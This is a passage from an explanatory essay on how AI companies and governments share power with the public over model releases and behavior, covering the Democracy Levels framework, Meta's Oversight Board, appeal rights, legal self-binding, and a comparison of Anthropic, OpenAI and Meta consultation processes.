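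Finally, most people don't have the time or training to judge a report on a model's hacking ability. They can still set the acceptable level of risk and leave experts to measure it, just as voters can help decide whether to build a bridge without inspecting it themselves. But experts are still learning how to measure the risks of AI, and neither a referendum nor a regulator would remove that uncertainty. An article in Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that scientists can test a drug with a known formula, whereas a model behaves differently depending on how people adapt it and what they connect it to.

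### Should governments decide on release and companies on behavior?

Many of these objections apply more to polls and citizens' panels than to elected governments. A government already has an electorate, can hire experts, can act without every group's agreement, and can bind all companies in its territory. This suggests a division of labor in which companies consult people about how their models behave, and an accountable government can stop a release.

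This arrangement is probably the most defensible of those available. The thousand people who spent a weekend advising a company would no longer be the only public check on it. They could stick to questions such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and nobody would have to treat their advice as approval of the March launch.

But the government has to be accountable, and the US government currently falls short because it has shown that it can stop a release without publishing the rules it follows. Nor can a company claim much public approval when the government lets its model through. The government cleared GPT-5.6 after a review prompted by security concerns, but that clearance did not make OpenAI's rules on political topics any more legitimate.

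Control over release can also turn into control over behavior. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that if a company can't earn revenue without the government's approval, an administration can extract concessions, including restrictions on speech. Conner, from the other side of politics, has a similar worry. The Trump administration has already issued an order against "woke AI", and he can easily imagine it secretly demanding changes to a model's content before allowing a release. An official might then use a private phone call to replace balanced rules about politics that a thousand people had spent a weekend agreeing on.

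One remedy is to limit the grounds on which officials can block a release. A law could let an agency block a model for specified dangers, such as serious help with cyberattacks, but not for the political opinions it expresses. The agency would have to publish its reasons, and a court could overturn its decision. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

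An agency limited to specified dangers, however, could not act on the view that children should not have companion chatbots at all, even ones that do well on safety tests. A legislature could ban them, as the EU did with emotion recognition at work. So it makes sense for elected lawmakers to decide which kinds of product are unacceptable, and for an agency to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous.

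This would still leave out people in other countries. The EU can protect its own residents by restricting a model in its market, but a small country may have little influence over a company that earns almost nothing there. Its residents may also be harmed by a model their government never allowed, for example if someone abroad uses it to attack their banks.

In the United States, the first step would be an act of Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Swenson reported that they stress the need to regulate AI. But a law that made the government explain its decisions on releases would limit President Trump's discretion, and he could veto it.

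## Which powers short of a veto would make consultation count, and do the companies grant them?

A law governing AI releases may take years, and it would still leave companies to decide how their models discuss politics. In the meantime, a company could give the people it consults some power beyond being heard, without letting them block a launch.

### Six levels of power

Ovadya and colleagues modeled their ranking of public power, the Democracy Levels framework, on the automation levels for self-driving cars, in which control passes in steps from the driver to the machine. Their example is a set of rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people:

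| Level | How the rules on persuasion come about | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes them alone | Everything |
| L1 | A public process produces recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes | When to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answer |
| L2 | A public process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company changes or refuses them by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand | When to ask, what to ask and a limited power to refuse |
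| L3 | The finished rules take effect, unless an established procedure finds them infeasible | When to ask and what to ask |
| L4 | A binding process starts automatically on a set condition, such as a new model being ready to deploy | The design of the system |
| L5 | Democratic bodies that check each other also decide when and how to update the rules | Nothing within this subject |

The step from L1 to L2 matters more than it may seem to. At L1, a recommendation lapses if the company does nothing, while at L2 it becomes a rule unless the company acts to keep it out and has a reason for doing so.

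The level can differ between decisions. In Ovadya and colleagues' example, a company is at L2 for releases and L4 for its behavior document. It could override the public on a release, but only on grounds it had already announced, and it could not override the public on the behavior document at all. A company can also limit the commitment, for instance by making the public's rules binding for two years.

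They don't think every company should give panels more power as fast as it can. If a panel is unrepresentative or poorly informed, making its decision binding just commits the company to a bad decision.

### Why Meta's board can restore a post but not change a policy

Meta's Oversight Board is an outside body that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. According to Fortune (2021), a five-member panel has 90 days to decide a case. Meta then has seven days to carry out the ruling unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta (2023) said that it responds publicly to these recommendations within 60 days but is not bound by them.

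Ovadya and colleagues therefore place the Board at L4 for individual posts and L1 for policy, though they note that it was not designed to represent the public.

The split probably exists because restoring one post takes Meta almost no money or effort, while a new policy can affect billions of posts, the software that sorts them and the company's revenue. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) promised to extend a ruling to identical posts only as far as was "technically and operationally feasible". A better argument for the split is that five people who have studied one post may not foresee how a general rule would affect all the others.

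Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two of the Board's members, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that it has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a good record for advice, but "in part" can mean anything from slight to nearly full adoption, and the percentage counts a small change of wording the same as a change that costs Meta money.

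Meta plans to test community notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, in 16 Latin American countries. In September, the Oversight Board (2026) welcomed Meta's decision to test carefully first, as the Board had recommended. But the Board had not yet received the first report it had requested on how Meta will decide whether a country is safe enough for a full launch. It also wanted Meta to publish data on the program's performance in the United States before expanding it. The Board can repeat these requests, but it can't delay the expansion until Meta answers.

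If an AI company copied the Board exactly, its users would be left mainly with the Board's weaker power, which is to advise on policy. A post stays online, so a ruling can restore it, but a chatbot's answer reaches one person, and the next person to ask gets different wording. If a chatbot disparages a candidate, correcting a single conversation would not help her. She needs a ruling on how the model talks about her in general, which is close to the kind of policy question that Meta kept the right to decide.

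### Adopt the advice or explain why not

Before its weekend with a thousand people, the company in the running example could announce that it will adopt every recommendation except those that are illegal, would seriously harm someone, or prove impossible to train. Suppose participants recommend that the chatbot always describe a tax proposal in both its supporters' and its opponents' terms. The company would have to add that sentence to its behavior document unless it named one of the three exceptions and explained why it applied. It could not refuse because balanced answers bore users. OpenAI's refusal in 2025 to allow political messages tailored to particular audiences would probably have qualified under the exception for serious harm.

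Anthropic's 2023 experiment came close to this. Ovadya and colleagues think it could have reached L2 if the company had decided in advance how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's principles, and L3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt the result.

The drawback is that participants have to write rules that work as they stand, which takes longer than a weekend and probably requires professional drafters. The company may also have to follow a rule that is harmless but annoying, such as one requiring a disclaimer before every political answer.

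A company could evade the results of a consultation by choosing grounds for refusal as broad as "user experience", or by adopting a proposed rule but never training the model to follow it. Letting someone else judge whether the grounds apply would address the first problem. The second is easier to catch if the company tests its models against the adopted rule and publishes the results. OpenAI already publishes tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec.

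Publishing a reason for each refusal is the easiest of these powers to grant, and a company can do it without promising to adopt anything. Meta replies to each Oversight Board recommendation, and its *Oversight Board recommendations* sorts the replies into categories such as "implementing in full", "implementing in part" and "assessing feasibility". OpenAI explained some of its refusals in 2025 but did not reply publicly when its council on well-being objected to erotica.

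A company can give stock reasons or spend years assessing feasibility, so the duty to give reasons needs a deadline and a reader who can send back a poor answer. Some reasons can't be made public because they would tell people how to misuse the model, but an outside reader bound by confidentiality could check them.

Published advice has some value even if the company never answers it. In 2025, a commission convened by OpenAI, whose members included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta, recommended that communities affected by AI have input into its development. The recommendations did not bind OpenAI, but the technology news site OODA Loop pointed out that people can use them to judge the company whether or not it adopts them.

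### A chance to question the launch

None of this helps someone who objects to the product itself. A company could let participants put release on the agenda if, say, a quarter of them ask. In the earlier example, where 55 of 100 people opposed a release, the company could still launch in March, but it would have to hear their case, let everyone rank "no release" against the two rules, and publish the result next to its decision.

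Bachmann and colleagues also want a democratic process, such as a council with expert advisers, to settle questions like how much weight each group's preferences get, so that the developer can't override people with a technical argument. The same reasoning applies to deciding what the consultation covers.

The main drawback for the company is a number that might embarrass it. Participants would also need some of the safety evidence, which the company may be unable to share widely. The obvious ways around the rule are to hold the discussion after signing up customers, when nobody could realistically cancel, or to call a new model an update. The right would therefore have to cover any change in abilities above a stated size and apply before the company commits itself, as the Aarhus Convention requires for participation.

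A stronger power is to delay a launch until the company has answered the objections. Britain's House of Lords has something similar, since it can hold up most bills for about a year but can't stop them for good. A delay is cheap compared with what it might prevent. Take the invented model from the discussion of vetoes, which has a 90% chance of producing benefits worth 10 a year and a 10% chance of being dangerous. A month's wait costs 0.9 × 10/12 = 0.75 in expected benefits. If p is the chance that the wait would reveal a real danger in time, and D is the damage the dangerous model would do, the wait is worthwhile when

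0.1 × p × D > 0.75

If the company can withdraw the model quickly and D is 50, a month's delay to answer objections makes sense only if p is above 15%. If it is publishing the weights and D is 500, p only has to be above 1.5%. So the delay makes sense for nearly any release of powerful open weights, but for an ordinary chatbot only when the objections are fairly good.

If a launch must wait until an objection has been answered, it is hard to settle who decides when that has happened. The company could meet its own standard with a brief reply on the morning of the launch. If a panel decides and can keep saying no, it has a veto. Limiting the delay to a month or two avoids both problems, although a company could wait that long without changing anything. It could also call its launch a preview for selected customers, so the rule would have to define a launch by how many people get access.

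OpenAI's board committee and its managers can already delay a release, but no consultation described so far gives the public that power.

### Someone else to run the consultation

Whoever runs a consultation picks the participants, writes the briefing and summarizes the answers. Ovadya and colleagues compare specialist organizers, such as the British charity Involve, to the vendors that supply voting systems. They think separating the organizer from the company helps prevent fraud and lets improvements spread between companies. Anthropic and Meta have both done this to some extent. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023, and Meta works with Stanford.

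An outside organizer costs money and knows less about the product than the company does, so it may write questions that make no sense to the people who train the model. More seriously, the company hires the organizer and may not hire it again if its panels keep producing awkward results.

Advisory bodies have the same problem. Cohen and Suzor list several that did not last. Google dissolved its AI ethics board after employees objected to some members. Twitter's Trust and Safety Council disappeared after the company changed owners. Most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting the board.

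Yoshino and Lemos would guard against this with funding that the company can't take back, fixed and staggered terms, and dismissal only for cause. The Oversight Board's rules also bar tying members' pay to their decisions. But Facebook picked the first members, who helped choose the rest. Yoshino and Lemos complain that the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve only one-year terms.

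Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in this question. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described the Oversight Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, and the Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) was an open letter to AI developers. But they also know better than most what an oversight body needs, and their list makes sense regardless of their interest.

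### Reopening the rules after release

People who advise a company before a launch have to guess how the model will behave. Six months later, they could read a sample of its answers about candidates and find that a rule they liked has made the model useless on local elections. *The urban right to AI* proposes that cities periodically decide again whether to keep their AI systems, with audits and ways for residents to seek redress. Similarly, a panel consulted on a behavior document could meet again on a fixed date, or whenever the company makes a major change, with the power to reopen any rule. Under this arrangement, OpenAI's rewrite of the Model Spec in October 2026 would have triggered a meeting before publication.

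Businesses that build on a model would dislike rules that keep changing, and retraining is expensive. A company could also weaken the review by choosing which answers the panel sees, so the panel should be able to run its own tests. Or it could argue that the model under review has already been replaced, which will usually be true, because models now change every few months. The review should therefore cover the same rule in each new model.

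An appeal handles individual grievances between reviews. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board, points out that Anthropic's document offers no appeal, remedy or outside review of the model's choices. Nossel wants users to get an explanation when a decision materially affects them and a way to contest "harmful outputs, unexplained refusals or patterns of error". If Claude declines a political question, for example, it should be able to explain why and say whether a less restrictive answer was possible.

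Nossel would extend this right to appeal to everyone the model affects, including the candidate who has never used it. The candidate might submit a hundred answers about herself and a hundred about her opponent. If the appeal body found a consistent difference, it could order the company to correct the model and then repeat the test with new questions, since the company could otherwise fix only the answers she submitted. Groups would also need the right to appeal, because a bias against small parties may not show up in the answers any one candidate submits.

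Appeals would be expensive for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and campaigns would file them for publicity. The Oversight Board copes by hearing only a small number of cases, so most people who appeal get nothing from it. An appeal body for a chatbot would also have to be selective, and would do best to choose cases that affect many people.

### Can a company legally bind itself?

A company can promise any of these powers in a blog post and withdraw the promise just as easily. Ovadya and colleagues therefore ask separately whether an organization has committed itself and whether it has the legal and technical means to be held to that commitment.

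One such means is a contract with an independent organizer or a trust, in which the company promises to publish reasons within 60 days or to wait a month before launching. But the two parties could usually agree to change it, and outsiders generally can't enforce a contract they did not sign. Cohen and Suzor suggest exceptions to that rule in related settings, such as letting public interest groups enforce the terms on which governments buy AI. A contract could name the participants or a campaign group as entitled to enforce it.

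A company can also write a commitment into its own structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance its mission against profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over that duty. Shareholders can also override the trust that elects most of its board. OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general is harder to escape because public officials can hold the company to it. That agreement covers safety and governance, not public views on how models should answer political questions, but nothing obvious prevents a company from making a similar agreement about consultation.

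Directors can't hand their legal duties to a panel, so a promise to follow whatever the panel decides would probably need exceptions for illegal or ruinous decisions. Promises about procedure are easier to make, because publishing reasons, funding an organizer for five years and waiting a month all leave the final decision with the board. A company may therefore be right that it can't legally give the public a veto, but that doesn't explain why it hasn't responded to the public's input.

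### How the existing processes compare

The table applies tests drawn from the law on consultation and critics of participation-washing. Ovadya and colleagues themselves rated the 2023 Anthropic experiment, Meta's forums and the Oversight Board. The other ratings are based on their definitions, and "advice" marks expert groups that have no more power than an L1 process and don't represent the public. "Unknown" is not a failing grade, since a company may have done more than is widely known.

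| Process | Was the question open? | Timing | Information given | Who decided | Refusals explained? | Power | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | On behavior, not release | Before training a research model | Short introduction, no discussion | The organizers; Anthropic for its products | For deleted statements; unknown for products | L1 | None |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | Only on prompts and answers OpenAI chose | Before a Model Spec update | Sample answers, not the Model Spec | OpenAI | Some | L1 | None |
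| Meta's forum on chatbots, 2023 | On behavior; unknown on release | Unknown | Balanced briefing and experts | Meta | Unknown | L1 | Unknown |
| Reviewers of Claude's constitution, 2026 | Unknown | Before publication | Unknown | Anthropic | Not in the announcement | Advice | Unknown |
| OpenAI's council on well-being | Yes, it opposed a whole feature | Before launch | Unknown | OpenAI | Not publicly | Advice | Unknown |
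| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | On risk, not behavior rules | While Anthropic was using the models | Access similar to an employee's | Anthropic | Redactions disclosed; otherwise unknown | Advice | Can publish its conclusions |
| Oversight Board on posts | Yes, remove or keep | After Meta's first decision | Submissions from the user and others | The Board | Meta may refuse only if the law requires it | L4 | Meta must restore or remove the post |
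| Oversight Board on policy | Yes, on the policy under review | Varies | Incomplete on community notes | Meta | Yes, within 60 days | L1 | None |

The best information went to people who were not asked about the rules. METR saw internal evidence that no survey participant will ever see, but its job was to judge risk, not to decide how Claude should discuss abortion. Members of the public who answered such questions had only a short introduction or a few sample answers to go on. Meta's forum gave participants more information but no more power than the others had.

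No AI developer in the table has agreed to adopt a proposed rule unless it can give a reason for refusing that it announced beforehand. Several of the entries marked "unknown" or "none" would be easy to change. For example, OpenAI could publish a reply to its council, and Anthropic could list its reviewers' objections.

### Better than before, or good enough?

Ovadya and colleagues argue that it is often more useful to compare a company with its own past or with its competitors than with a "platonic ideal". Companies, organizers and the public all need practice, and an organization that hands over too much power too soon may produce a fiasco that discredits the whole idea. Clear levels of democracy also make it easier to catch a company that overstates how democratic it is. Ovadya and colleagues note that the gap between democratic promises and reality has often driven reform.

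Critics answer that almost anything looks like progress from a low starting point. Cohen and Suzor stress that the company still judges which recommendations are feasible, and that it has little incentive to respond to people who can't challenge it. A panel can also miss a harm that falls on a small group, because most panel members will never experience it. A higher level would not necessarily fix that, because a company could bind itself at L3 to a panel's narrow decision about political answers and still offer nothing to a candidate whom those answers treat unfairly.

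Critics can also point to the framework's tool for helping organizations choose a level, which counts the chance of "decreased criticism or consequences" as a reason to share more power. It is legitimate for a company to want less criticism, and it may do something worthwhile to get it. But a company that shares power for this reason will be tempted to stop sharing it once the criticism ends.

OpenAI and Anthropic consult more people than they did three years ago, but the people they consult have no more power over the result. OpenAI reached L1 with its early pilot studies and has stayed there. Anthropic may have moved back toward L0 on its constitution, if Abiri is right about the 2026 text.
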